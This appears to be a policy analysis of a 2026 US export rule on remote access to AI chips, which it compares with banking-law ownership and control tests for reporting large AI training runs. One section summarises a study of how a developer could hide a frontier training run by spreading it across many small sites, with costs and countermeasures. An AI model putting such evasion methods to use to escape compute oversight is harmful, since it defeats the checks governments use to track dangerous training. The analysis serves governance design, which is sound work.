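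National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the clause doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed in Texas have not left the country. A Chinese company that rents chips there is outside the rule. This gap is odd, but American officials can at least question a Texan host directly.

The threshold counts the computing power that listed-country customers receive, whatever the size of the site. A hall of 800 H100s that serves only companies from Beijing exceeds it, even though a hall of 50,000 that serves only Japanese companies does not. Sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which pool their machines and share work, even if their only link is digital. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for Chinese customers therefore supply about 12.7 million TPP and exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final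 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve listed-country customers from the rest.

The words "to or for" also cover some indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble applies them to a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a listed-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. The third case is very broad. A French developer might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a translation model, then sell access to hundreds of customers, including a bank in Shanghai. On a literal reading, the data centre would have supplied that computing power "for" the bank. Selling someone a finished model is poor evidence that the training was done for them, so Commerce could sensibly drop the third case after the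 comment period ends in January 2027.

A data centre can also come under the rule long after its chips arrive. Suppose a Japanese operator imports 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later rents half of them to a company from Shenzhen. The department treats the new use as a transfer within Japan, even though the chips haven't moved. The "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original import. When a financing vehicle owns the chips and another company runs them, it's unclear from this wording which of them should apply. The operator is the better choice because it signs up the customers.

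Data centres that supplied "significant" computing power to listed-country companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. After that, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant", though Commerce seems to intend the 12,000,000 threshold.

An exporter must obtain enough information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks to show that it doesn't know of a restricted use. If the data centre won't or can't answer, that is a red flag, and the exporter is presumed to know of a restricted use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a data centre has sold capacity to a reseller that won't name its customers. But an exporter that can't get an answer can decline the sale, so the presumption is easier to defend here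 than for a company whose machines are already running.

The rule exempts computing power that customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. This covers a shop's product suggestions but not systems that generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. A host would struggle to verify that a customer was keeping to the permitted use, because recommender systems need training too. Even software that recognised training perfectly would not show whether the model was being trained to recommend products or write code, so the host would largely have to rely on the customer's account.

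### Headquarters and ownership

The licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The note on exporters' checks covers the wider question of whether anyone in a listed country has "direct or indirect ownership or control" of a data centre's customers.

Accounts of the rule often blur the licence requirement and the ownership wording. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) presents the ownership wording as following directly from the licence requirement, as if both described the same customers. Holland & Knight suggest that "ultimate parent" has a broad meaning in the note, covering control as well as ownership.

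An AI laboratory headquartered in Singapore might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. Its founder lives in Shanghai, owns 60% of the shares and makes every important decision. A fund in Beijing owns another 30%. The checks should reveal both owners. But because the laboratory's headquarters are in Singapore and the founder is a person, not a parent company with its own headquarters, the wording of the licence requirement probably allows the data centre to serve the laboratory without a licence. The data centre would need a licence if a company in Beijing owned all the shares, even if that company never interfered.

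The note is better read as guidance on what evidence exporters should collect than as a change to the licence requirement. Ownership is useful evidence because a company with a Singapore address may actually be headquartered in Beijing. According to National Law Review, the preamble says the checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. But the note doesn't clearly tell exporters what to do about a worrying fact such as a founder in Shanghai, and unlike the suspended Affiliates Rule, it sets no ownership percentage. Many exporters will probably ask for a licence or refuse the sale, in which case control will matter more in practice than the text requires.

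### The tests behind the clauses

| Clause | Who has to act | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before shipping | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Causation, with knowledge |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Nobody; it decides which customers count | Potential control, in a simplified form |
| Checks on ownership or control | Exporter, using the data centre's records | Potential control |
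| Unanswered questions | Exporter | Causation, with presumed knowledge |
| Later change of use | Owner, operator or other transferring party | Causation |
| Existing services, 90 days | Data centre | Causation; the clause doesn't mention knowledge |
| Recommender exemption | Exporter reports it | None; it depends on the purpose of the computing |

No clause uses the finance test or places a duty on whoever directs the training. The rule exists because of the Chinese developer, yet the developer has nothing to file. This makes sense if the aim is to deny the developer the machines, because the exporter and the operator need American goods and are likely to obey. It is a poor way to learn about the model, because the applicant did not train it.

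### How much training the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed 12,000,000. Dividing that TPP by 16, the number of bits, gives a top speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second. If the 758 chips run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, and do nothing but train one model with 16-bit numbers, they perform:

758 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

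That is about 1/43 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. Reaching that threshold in the same 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s. Training on 8-bit numbers would double the smaller run's total to about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below the threshold.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s are enough. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

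There is a case for a low threshold, because the department also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them. And 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP isn't trivial, since it is 23 times the level at which an American must notify the Treasury of an investment in a Chinese developer. But the threshold measures speed without accounting for time. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for three years and perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations while staying below it, whereas one that rents 760 for a weekend exceeds it despite performing about 5 × 10²², roughly a five-hundredth as many. A threshold in chip-hours would track training better.

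### The claim that a 2023 rule already covered this

Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), American rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to most of the world if the chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. Exporters commonly took this entity to be the company that received the chips. Commerce now says in the preamble that the control was never limited to recipients. It reads "for" as also covering a listed-country company that buys the chips through someone else, or that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power.

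This reading and the new threshold can give opposite answers.

| H100s in the data centre | Chinese customer's share | TPP the customer receives | Above the new threshold? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 9.5 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 60% | 19 million | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 10% | 158 million | Yes | No |

The customer in the last row has almost 17 times as much computing power as the one in the first, so the 50% reading is a bad guide to what a customer could train. It is more useful for showing whom the data centre serves.

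If the department is right, companies that have supplied such data centres since 2023 may have broken the law without knowing it. The department tells them to disclose any violations themselves. National Law Review objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster call the department's statements about earlier projects "significant but contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney say that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

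The department can reasonably argue that "for" should cover something that "to" does not. If an exporter knew in 2024 that a hall of chips would serve a single Chinese company from the day it opened, those chips could naturally be described as "for" that company. The argument is much weaker for a customer with 51% of a shared site, because nobody reading "for an entity" in 2023 could have worked out that the threshold was 50%. Early in November 2026, Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That shows a large exporter was using nearly the same threshold just before the rule appeared, but not that exporters understood the rule that way three years earlier.

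### Can export law cover a service?

The dispute over the 2023 rule is partly about whether Commerce has any power over rented computing. In January 2009 the department advised that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes the department's advice that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For example, a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a cluster in Malaysia receives results, but the chips stay in Malaysia.

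The remote access rule mostly avoids this problem by regulating chips. The duty on exporters is the easiest to justify, because a chip does cross a border and export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with the goods.

The clause on later changes is more debatable. The export regulations already treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the department can rely on that text. But the Japanese operator in the earlier example only took on a new customer, and requiring a licence for that comes very close to licensing the service.

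The demand that existing data centres get a licence within 90 days looks weakest. An operator that keeps the same machines and customers hasn't shipped anything or changed how the machines are used. WilmerHale observe that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Operators may comply anyway, because those that want new American chips next year can't risk the department refusing them. The 2018 law behind the regulations also exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a court may not consider the question until the department penalises someone.

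The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question of authority. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if the access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The Senate has not passed it.

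Opponents of the remote access rule can cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the authority to issue it. According to WilmerHale, the department had pressed for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law before it could regulate remote access. If so, its claim to have had much of that power since 2023 is awkward. Its defenders can answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, to avoid lawsuits. The bill would also do more than the rule, because Commerce could require a license for the rental itself without having to find a shipment or a change of use.

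The Remote Access Security Act doesn't seem likely to pass this year. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Those bills are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which deal with export licences, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

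### Chinese training in South-East Asia

Chinese companies' use of rented chips in South-East Asia is well known. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge said companies in the region could legally buy high-end chips and rent them to Chinese developers competing at the cutting edge (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among the top importers of advanced chips, though some of those chips were probably smuggled on to China. Import figures and leases don't show what a customer trained.

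Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is the best-known case. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department says it began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the following month. American agents and Singaporean police have inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the US Justice Department has taken over the criminal investigation. Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating whether servers or chips that passed through Malaysia went on to other countries in breach of declarations or other rules.

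Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, an allegation still under investigation in mid-November 2026. Its business also includes renting chips to Chinese companies, which is a separate matter. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal under any reading of the law. Whether the rentals broke the law before November 2026 depends on the disputed meaning of "for an entity", and perhaps on whether Chinese customers used more than half of any one site.

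Megaspeed would now need a licence to start supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers on chips it already has. This helps officials, who previously had to prove that someone had moved the chips or had shipped them for a prohibited customer. But smugglers are unlikely to apply, so the rule will mostly affect operators that want to keep buying American chips openly.

### American developers abroad

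When an American developer trains a model abroad, its own government can ask it about the training. Suppose a developer based in California rents 33,000 H100s from a Malaysian company and trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 89 days at 40% utilisation. Who counts as a developer under SB 53 or the July FRONTIER Act doesn't depend on where the machines are, so the California developer would have to file the same reports as for a run at Abilene.

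Federal officials also get information from chip suppliers. The remote access rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which it classes as having a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight list a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. For the first five countries, no licence is needed under this clause if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month the parties and their parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, and their TPP.

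It isn't clear whether this exemption covers the Californian developer. The Malaysian company receives the chips, and the developer only uses them through a network. By the reasoning in the 2009 advice, the developer receives a service, so the Malaysian company is the end user and its supplier needs a licence. But when Commerce explains the 2023 rule, it calls a data centre's main customer a "remote end user", so a developer could reasonably argue that it is the end user. The final rule should specify which reading is right, because the answer determines whether a supplier must file a report or wait for permission.

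The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power American companies could move abroad. According to Mondaq, companies with its broadest authorisation would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips, measured by total processing performance (TPP), in the United States and certain allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have included the chips of parents and subsidiaries, so a group could not avoid the limit by transferring its foreign chips to another of its companies. No more than 7% could have gone to any single country outside the allied group. A company with a million H100s could still have placed 70,000 in one such country, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 42 days. The caps would have kept most of the chips in the United States and friendly countries, but officials would not have learned from them about any training run.

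With the caps and the control on model weights both gone, a duty on the developer is the obvious way to review American training abroad. The duty should cover where the weights will be kept and who guards them, because a foreign government or a determined thief with access to the building could take them regardless of what Washington had approved. The developer can describe these arrangements, so the United States would not need to question a Malaysian landlord.

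### Objections to the American approach

China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its complaint about other countries deserves an answer. A Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese customer may break no Malaysian law, yet it must collect details of its customers' owners, pass them to an American supplier and ask Washington before it signs certain contracts. China could make a similar claim over foreign products that contain its rare earths, and American companies would surely object.

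The rule also puts pressure on host governments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists measures the department may consider against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower export-control status. Singapore and Malaysia are among the five countries listed as higher-risk, even though both are investigating suspected chip diversion. Officials who need local police to inspect a data centre have a practical reason to be careful with such threats.

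Other critics expect the rule to help Chinese chipmakers. The economist Haishi Li told Pak that more expensive access to American chips would slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but leave the whole Chinese market to local manufacturers. Triolo said those manufacturers have not kept up with demand but could start to in 2027. If they do, American control over foreign-hosted training will weaken, because the rule does not cover a cluster of Chinese chips unless those chips also depend on American technology. The rule also makes no exception for American companies that run data centres abroad, so it gives up some of the benefit Fist saw in keeping foreign customers with providers that the US government can question.

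Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. But the United States was licensing direct sales to China in the same year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the government approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Few seem to have arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping its chip model. The two policies are formally consistent, because both require a licence. But a Malaysian operator might question why it must apply to rent Alibaba 758 chips when Washington had approved Alibaba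 to buy about a hundred times as many.

A duty to notify would be easier to defend than a licence requirement at such a low threshold. Operators could report when they lease to customers from listed countries, and the United States could require a licence only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model within a few months. Host governments might collect the reports themselves, as Malaysia already plans to do for chip imports and power use.

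## How companies can fall outside each test, and how the tests can be combined

Suppose Alder, a developer in Singapore, trains a model on 40,000 H100s in Norway. Birch, an investment company in Shanghai, owns 45% of Alder's voting shares. A pension fund owns 5%, and the founders and staff own the rest, none of them more than 10%. Cedar, a financing company with no other business, bought the machines and leases them to Alder. Dune owns the hall, rents it to Alder and keeps the machines running. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the training run takes:

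40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, prices an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover servers and networking. At those prices, Cedar would have spent about $2 billion. Alder earned $300 million last year and spends $800 million a year on AI research, including its rent. Birch's revenue is $20 billion, and nobody at Birch has ever told Alder what to train.

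To leave jurisdiction aside, suppose all three countries require advance notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials would want a description of the run from Alder, an account of Birch's power over Alder's managers, and Dune's count of the machines. Cedar could tell them only the number of chips, which they would already know.

| Test | Who must give notice | Who is missed | Who is caught needlessly |
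|---|---|---|---|
| Actual control | Alder | Birch, Dune | Nobody |
| Potential control, by power | Alder, Birch | Dune | Cedar, if its right to take back the chips counts |
| Potential control, by owning at least half | Nobody | Alder, Birch, Dune | Nobody |
| Finance, by revenue above $500 million | Nobody, unless Birch's revenue counts | Alder, Birch, Dune | Nobody |
| Finance, by buying shares | Birch, the pension fund | Alder, Dune | The pension fund |
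| Causation, with knowledge | Alder, Cedar, Dune | Birch, unless money counts as a contribution | Cedar |

If the holders of 80% of the votes take part in a shareholders' meeting, Birch's 45% makes up 56% of the votes cast, which is enough to choose the board.

Alder falls outside the revenue test even though its model is well above the compute threshold. Under California's SB 53, Birch's revenue would also count if Birch were an "affiliate" of Alder, which depends on whether Birch, with a 45% stake, is "controlling" Alder. So a financial test can still depend on who controls the company.

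### Changing one fact at a time

| Test | Birch's stake rises to 51% | Alder uses two clouds | Birch spins Alder off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual control | No change | No change | No change |
| Potential control, by power | No change | No change | Birch probably drops out |
| Potential control, by owning at least half | Birch must give notice | No change | No change |
| Finance, by revenue | Alder must give notice | No change | Birch's revenue no longer counts |
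| Finance, by buying shares | Birch reports another purchase | No change | No new notice, because nobody bought shares |
| Causation | No change | The hosts may drop out | No change |

**The stake rises to 51%.** Birch buys another 6% from the founders. Little changes inside Alder, because Birch could already choose the board. But Birch is now the majority owner, and under the law its $20 billion of revenue clearly counts towards Alder's.

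The purchase could also affect Dune. With 51%, Birch would almost certainly be Alder's ultimate parent under the American remote access rule. Dune's hall in Norway would then supply a Chinese-owned company with about 53 times the rule's threshold, so Dune or Cedar might need an American licence for machines that were already running. At 45%, whether Birch counts as the parent depends on how broadly officials read "ultimate parent".

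**Alder splits the run between two clouds.** It leaves Cedar and Dune and rents 20,000 H100s from each of two cloud providers. Each provider performs about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a host's duty that starts at 10²⁶ operations applies to neither, but Alder must still give its own notice.

American banks face a similar problem with cash. Under a regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, a bank must treat multiple cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank must count transactions at all its domestic branches, but this rule doesn't require it to ask about the customer's transactions at other banks. A similar rule for AI would combine a customer's compute use across a provider's own sites but still miss Alder's split.

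A lower reporting threshold for hosts would help officials detect training split among several providers. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to set warnings when a customer's chip-hours reach given fractions of the legal threshold. If hosts reported to the government at 10²⁵ FLOP, officials could add the reports together, and Alder would need at least 13 providers to keep each one below that threshold. But officials would also receive more reports about customers who never come near 10²⁶ FLOP.

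**The developer is spun off.** Birch distributes most of its Alder shares to its own shareholders and keeps 16% of Alder. At the same 80% turnout, it would cast only 20% of the votes, so it could no longer choose the board by itself. But the directors it chose are still in office and may keep doing what Birch wants.

US banking law covers this case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) presumes that a company keeps control if it held control through votes or board appointments within the past two years and still has at least 15% of a class of votes. The presumption does not apply if an unconnected holder has at least half of every class. Birch would remain covered with 16% but not with 14%, so its lawyers would probably advise it to sell enough additional shares to fall below 15%.

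A different kind of spin-off could avoid the compute threshold. Halfway through the run, Alder might transfer the engineers and the partly trained model to a new company. Each company could then claim to have used only 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, unless the law applies its threshold to the model, as the July FRONTIER Act does.

### Training without a single host

A company might split a training run across sites to get round the limits of local power grids rather than to evade oversight. Rahman cites earlier work by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Each site would still be large enough to notice.

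Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies a developer that is trying to hide. Rahman assumes the developer uses ordinary internet connections to link sites that each have no more computing power than 16 H100s. A treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration at that size. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments and didn't train a model this way.

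In this kind of training, each site or small group of sites works on its own copy of the model for a while, and then they exchange and average their changes. They communicate far less than chips in a cluster do, but the copies drift apart and some of the work is wasted. The simulator estimates the useful part by multiplying the operations performed by an efficiency factor:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

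- η_H is the loss from exchanging changes only every H steps, about 2–10% in the runs Rahman modelled.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing those changes, about 1%.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and usually matters most.
- η_act is the loss from compressing the data that sites pass to one another when a single copy of the model is too big for one site. Otherwise it is 1.

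Small sites have little memory, so the developer tends to train a model that is too small for the amount of training it gets. A further penalty, χ, accounts for this.

In Rahman's largest example, η is about 0.39 and χ is about 0.21. The machines perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to do the useful work that 10²⁶ operations would do in one cluster, and the resulting model is only about as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A statute that counts operations performed would therefore cover a dispersed run at a lower level of model quality than an efficient run, provided the government knew about the dispersed run.

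Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP of useful work, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶, and that the developer would take about two years. Cedar's $2 billion cluster does slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP of useful work in 90 days. Dispersal is therefore cheap at the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10²⁵ FLOP) and very expensive at California's threshold (10²⁶ FLOP).

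The two-year figure assumes that a treaty has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that in today's market a developer should spend no more than about four and a half months on a training run, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Rahman argues that a six-month limit wouldn't undermine the overall finding. But each of these set-ups only just reaches its target in two years, so in six months it would do only about a quarter of the work. A well-funded company could buy enough extra machines to reach 10²⁵ in that time, but it might not be able to afford enough for 10²⁶.

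There is also little evidence at the top of the range. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶, and the main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of much smaller models. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures for the largest runs very uncertain.

The study doesn't measure how often anyone would be caught. It gives these judgements of how well each countermeasure would work:

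| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registering sites by chip memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
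| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

A chip registry works well because training across dispersed sites takes more chips than training in one cluster, though the location checks depend on features that can't be added to many chips already in use. Whistleblowing is a good fit because a run spread over thousands of sites needs many people to install and repair the machines. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The memory rule would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

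The causation test depends most on a run having one host or a few large ones. Any version of potential control that relies on a supplier's power to switch off the machines has the same weakness, because no supplier here can stop more than a small part of the run. The actual-control test still identifies the right company, as does a test of power over the developer, but officials may never learn of the run. Financial records remain the most useful, because thousands of small sites still need billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Rahman thinks investigators could easily spot purchases on that scale by private companies in market economies.

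### What banks ask about owners

American banks already combine an ownership test with a control test when a company opens an account. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires the bank to identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of the company, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. Between zero and four people can meet the ownership test, but the bank must always name one person under the control test.

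This works as a minimum. If Alder opened an account, the bank would have its chief executive's name even if no individual owned a quarter of the company. But the rule covers only people, and Birch is a company. If stakes are multiplied, a person would need about 56% of Birch to own 25% of Alder through it. If Birch had many small shareholders, none of them would meet the ownership test. An AI version should cover companies as well as people.

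A company can satisfy the control test by naming its chief executive, even if an investor with a 20% stake and a veto over the budget makes the important decisions. The bank may also rely on what the company tells it, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on that information.

One exemption would be a bad fit for AI. A bank doesn't have to identify the owners of a customer financing the purchase or lease of equipment if the bank pays the vendor or lessor directly. (The exemption doesn't cover accounts through which the customer can pay other people.) A lender that paid a chip seller on Cedar's behalf might therefore never have to ask who owned Cedar.

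Banks originally had to repeat these checks each time a customer opened another account. In February 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) dropped that requirement because it was duplicative. Banks must still check when a customer opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when their own risk procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). A cloud provider could similarly check Alder's owners at the start and after a change in ownership, rather than for every lease.

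That correction came almost ten years after the rule was adopted in 2016. Congress had also set a January 2025 deadline for a wider revision, but DLA Piper (2026) noted that FinCEN still hadn't proposed one in March 2026. Developers change their financing much faster than FinCEN has revised this rule.

### The Federal Reserve's tiers

The Federal Reserve supervises companies that control banks, so it has to decide which investors are in control. Its *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) describes a statute under which a company controls another if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, if it controls the election of most directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a "controlling influence". Congress added the last criterion in 1970 because investors could stay just below the fixed thresholds and still direct a bank.

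An investor with less than 5% of the votes is presumed not to have control. Between 5% and 25%, the more votes an investor has, the less additional evidence is needed to presume control.

| Share of any class of votes | Examples of what else creates a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| At least 5% | A quarter of the board; the chief executive; a contractual right to restrict major decisions; business worth 10% of the company's revenue or expenses |
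| At least 10% | Business worth 5% of revenue or expenses, or on terms that aren't market terms |
| At least 15% | The chair of the board; any senior manager; business worth 2% of revenue or expenses |
| Any | A third of total equity, including non-voting shares; a contract to manage the company; consolidating it in the investor's accounts |

The business thresholds would matter a great deal for AI because developers spend so much on computing power. A cloud provider with 5% of a developer's votes would meet the first threshold if it received a tenth of the developer's spending. The Federal Reserve originally proposed to count business that was important to either the investor or the other company. It dropped business that was important only to the investor after commenters pointed out that an investor's dependence on a deal gives it a motive to interfere but no power to do so.

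The accounting presumption is useful for Cedar because Alder owns no shares in it. If Alder guarantees Cedar's debts and decides where Cedar's chips go, American accounting rules would probably make Alder include Cedar in its own accounts. On the Federal Reserve's approach, Alder would then be presumed to control Cedar, and one filing could cover both companies.

Ordinary loan conditions create a presumption only if the lender also holds at least 5% of a class of votes. This spares most lenders the uncertainty they faced after *Fleet Factors*.

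A company that receives a preliminary finding of control has 30 days to offer a plan for ending the relationship, apply for approval, or contest the finding and ask for a hearing. To contest it, the company can submit its agreements and a description of all its dealings with the other company, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). Birch couldn't successfully contest a finding this way, because 45% of the votes counts as control under the statute itself.

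Some commenters said the tiers' thresholds were too low and would discourage investment in start-ups, and several thought Congress had meant to cover only something closer to "actual control". At least one had the opposite concern, that investors would gain more influence over banks without being supervised. The Federal Reserve kept most of the proposal and said it broadly matched existing practice.

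### Combining the tests for AI

A law on AI training could borrow from these models in several ways. In the original case, three designs would divide the work like this:

| Company | Developer's duty, host as backup | Wide reporting, narrow approval | Finance as a sign of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Gives notice and seeks any approval | Gives notice and seeks any approval | Gives notice and seeks any approval |
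| Birch | Nothing | Reports its votes and vetoes | Reports its powers unless it disproves control |
| Cedar | Nothing | Reports the chips and the lease | Nothing extra if Alder's filing covers it |
| Dune | Checks Alder's receipt and reports if there is none | Reports the site, machines and power | Nothing |

#### The developer first, then the host

Alder would notify the government and get a receipt stating the number of chips and the dates. Dune would compare the receipt with its contract before switching on the machines. If there were no receipt, or it covered only 10,000 chips, Dune would have to report what it knew. This duty to report adds a second check to Heim and colleagues' idea of making customers prove that they have given notice.

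Executive Order 14110 and the remote access rule also gave duties to more than one kind of company. According to National Law Review, the remote access rule requires suppliers that ship without a licence to warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one. A similar warning about training would make it hard for Dune to claim it didn't know about its backup duty.

Dune has little work to do, since it checks one document per large lease. The government has to issue receipts quickly, or expensive machines will stand idle. Duplicate reports should be rare because Dune files a report only when something is wrong.

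However, the backup is weakest in two cases where officials most need it. A developer that owns its machines and its building has no host to check on it, and when a training run is dispersed, each host sees too little of it to ask for a receipt. The design also gives officials no information about Birch. A chip registry would partly make up for the missing host checks, and a separate duty to disclose large shareholders would bring Birch to officials' attention.

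#### Many reports, one approval

In the wider design, all four companies report but only Alder needs permission. Belfield (2024) sets out a similar path in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers would notify the government before large runs, and auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the biggest data centres. Regulators might eventually have to approve certain runs in advance. If a run broke the rules, developers and data centres could both face sanctions, depending on how far each was to blame.

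Banking law also applies its lighter duty to more investors than its heavier one. Some commenters on the 2020 rule pointed out that the Change in Bank Control Act requires an investor to file a one-time notice, whereas control under the Bank Holding Company Act brings permanent supervision, with examinations and limits on the investor's other business. They argued that the two Acts should therefore not share one definition of control.

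This design has the highest risk of duplicate reports. Alder, Cedar and Dune would all report the same 40,000 chips. Giving each run a single reference number, or asking each company only for facts it knows first-hand, would prevent most of this duplication. The total number of reports need not be large. Belfield expected only five to ten companies to matter and frontier developers to train once or twice a year. If ten developers each trained twice a year and each run required four reports, there would be 80 reports a year.

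Those numbers depend on frontier training staying concentrated, which is the design's most vulnerable assumption. Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less attractive. If the government lowered its thresholds to catch small sites, it would receive reports from thousands of universities and ordinary businesses. A developer hiding a dangerous run would still file nothing, and the extra reports would make that run harder to find.

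#### Investment as a sign of control

The last design treats an investor's money as evidence of control, which the investor can rebut. A law might presume control when an investor has 25% of the votes, a third of the total equity, or 5% of the votes while supplying a tenth of what the developer spends. Birch would have to report its powers over Alder unless it could show that it had no significant ones, perhaps through a binding promise to stay passive. The presumption would not cover the pension fund, which has a 5% stake and no other dealings with Alder.

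Reports would overlap less than under the wider design, though several large investors in one developer might describe the same shareholder agreement. Most of the cost would be legal work, since investors would pay lawyers to map their contracts and officials would need staff who could read them.

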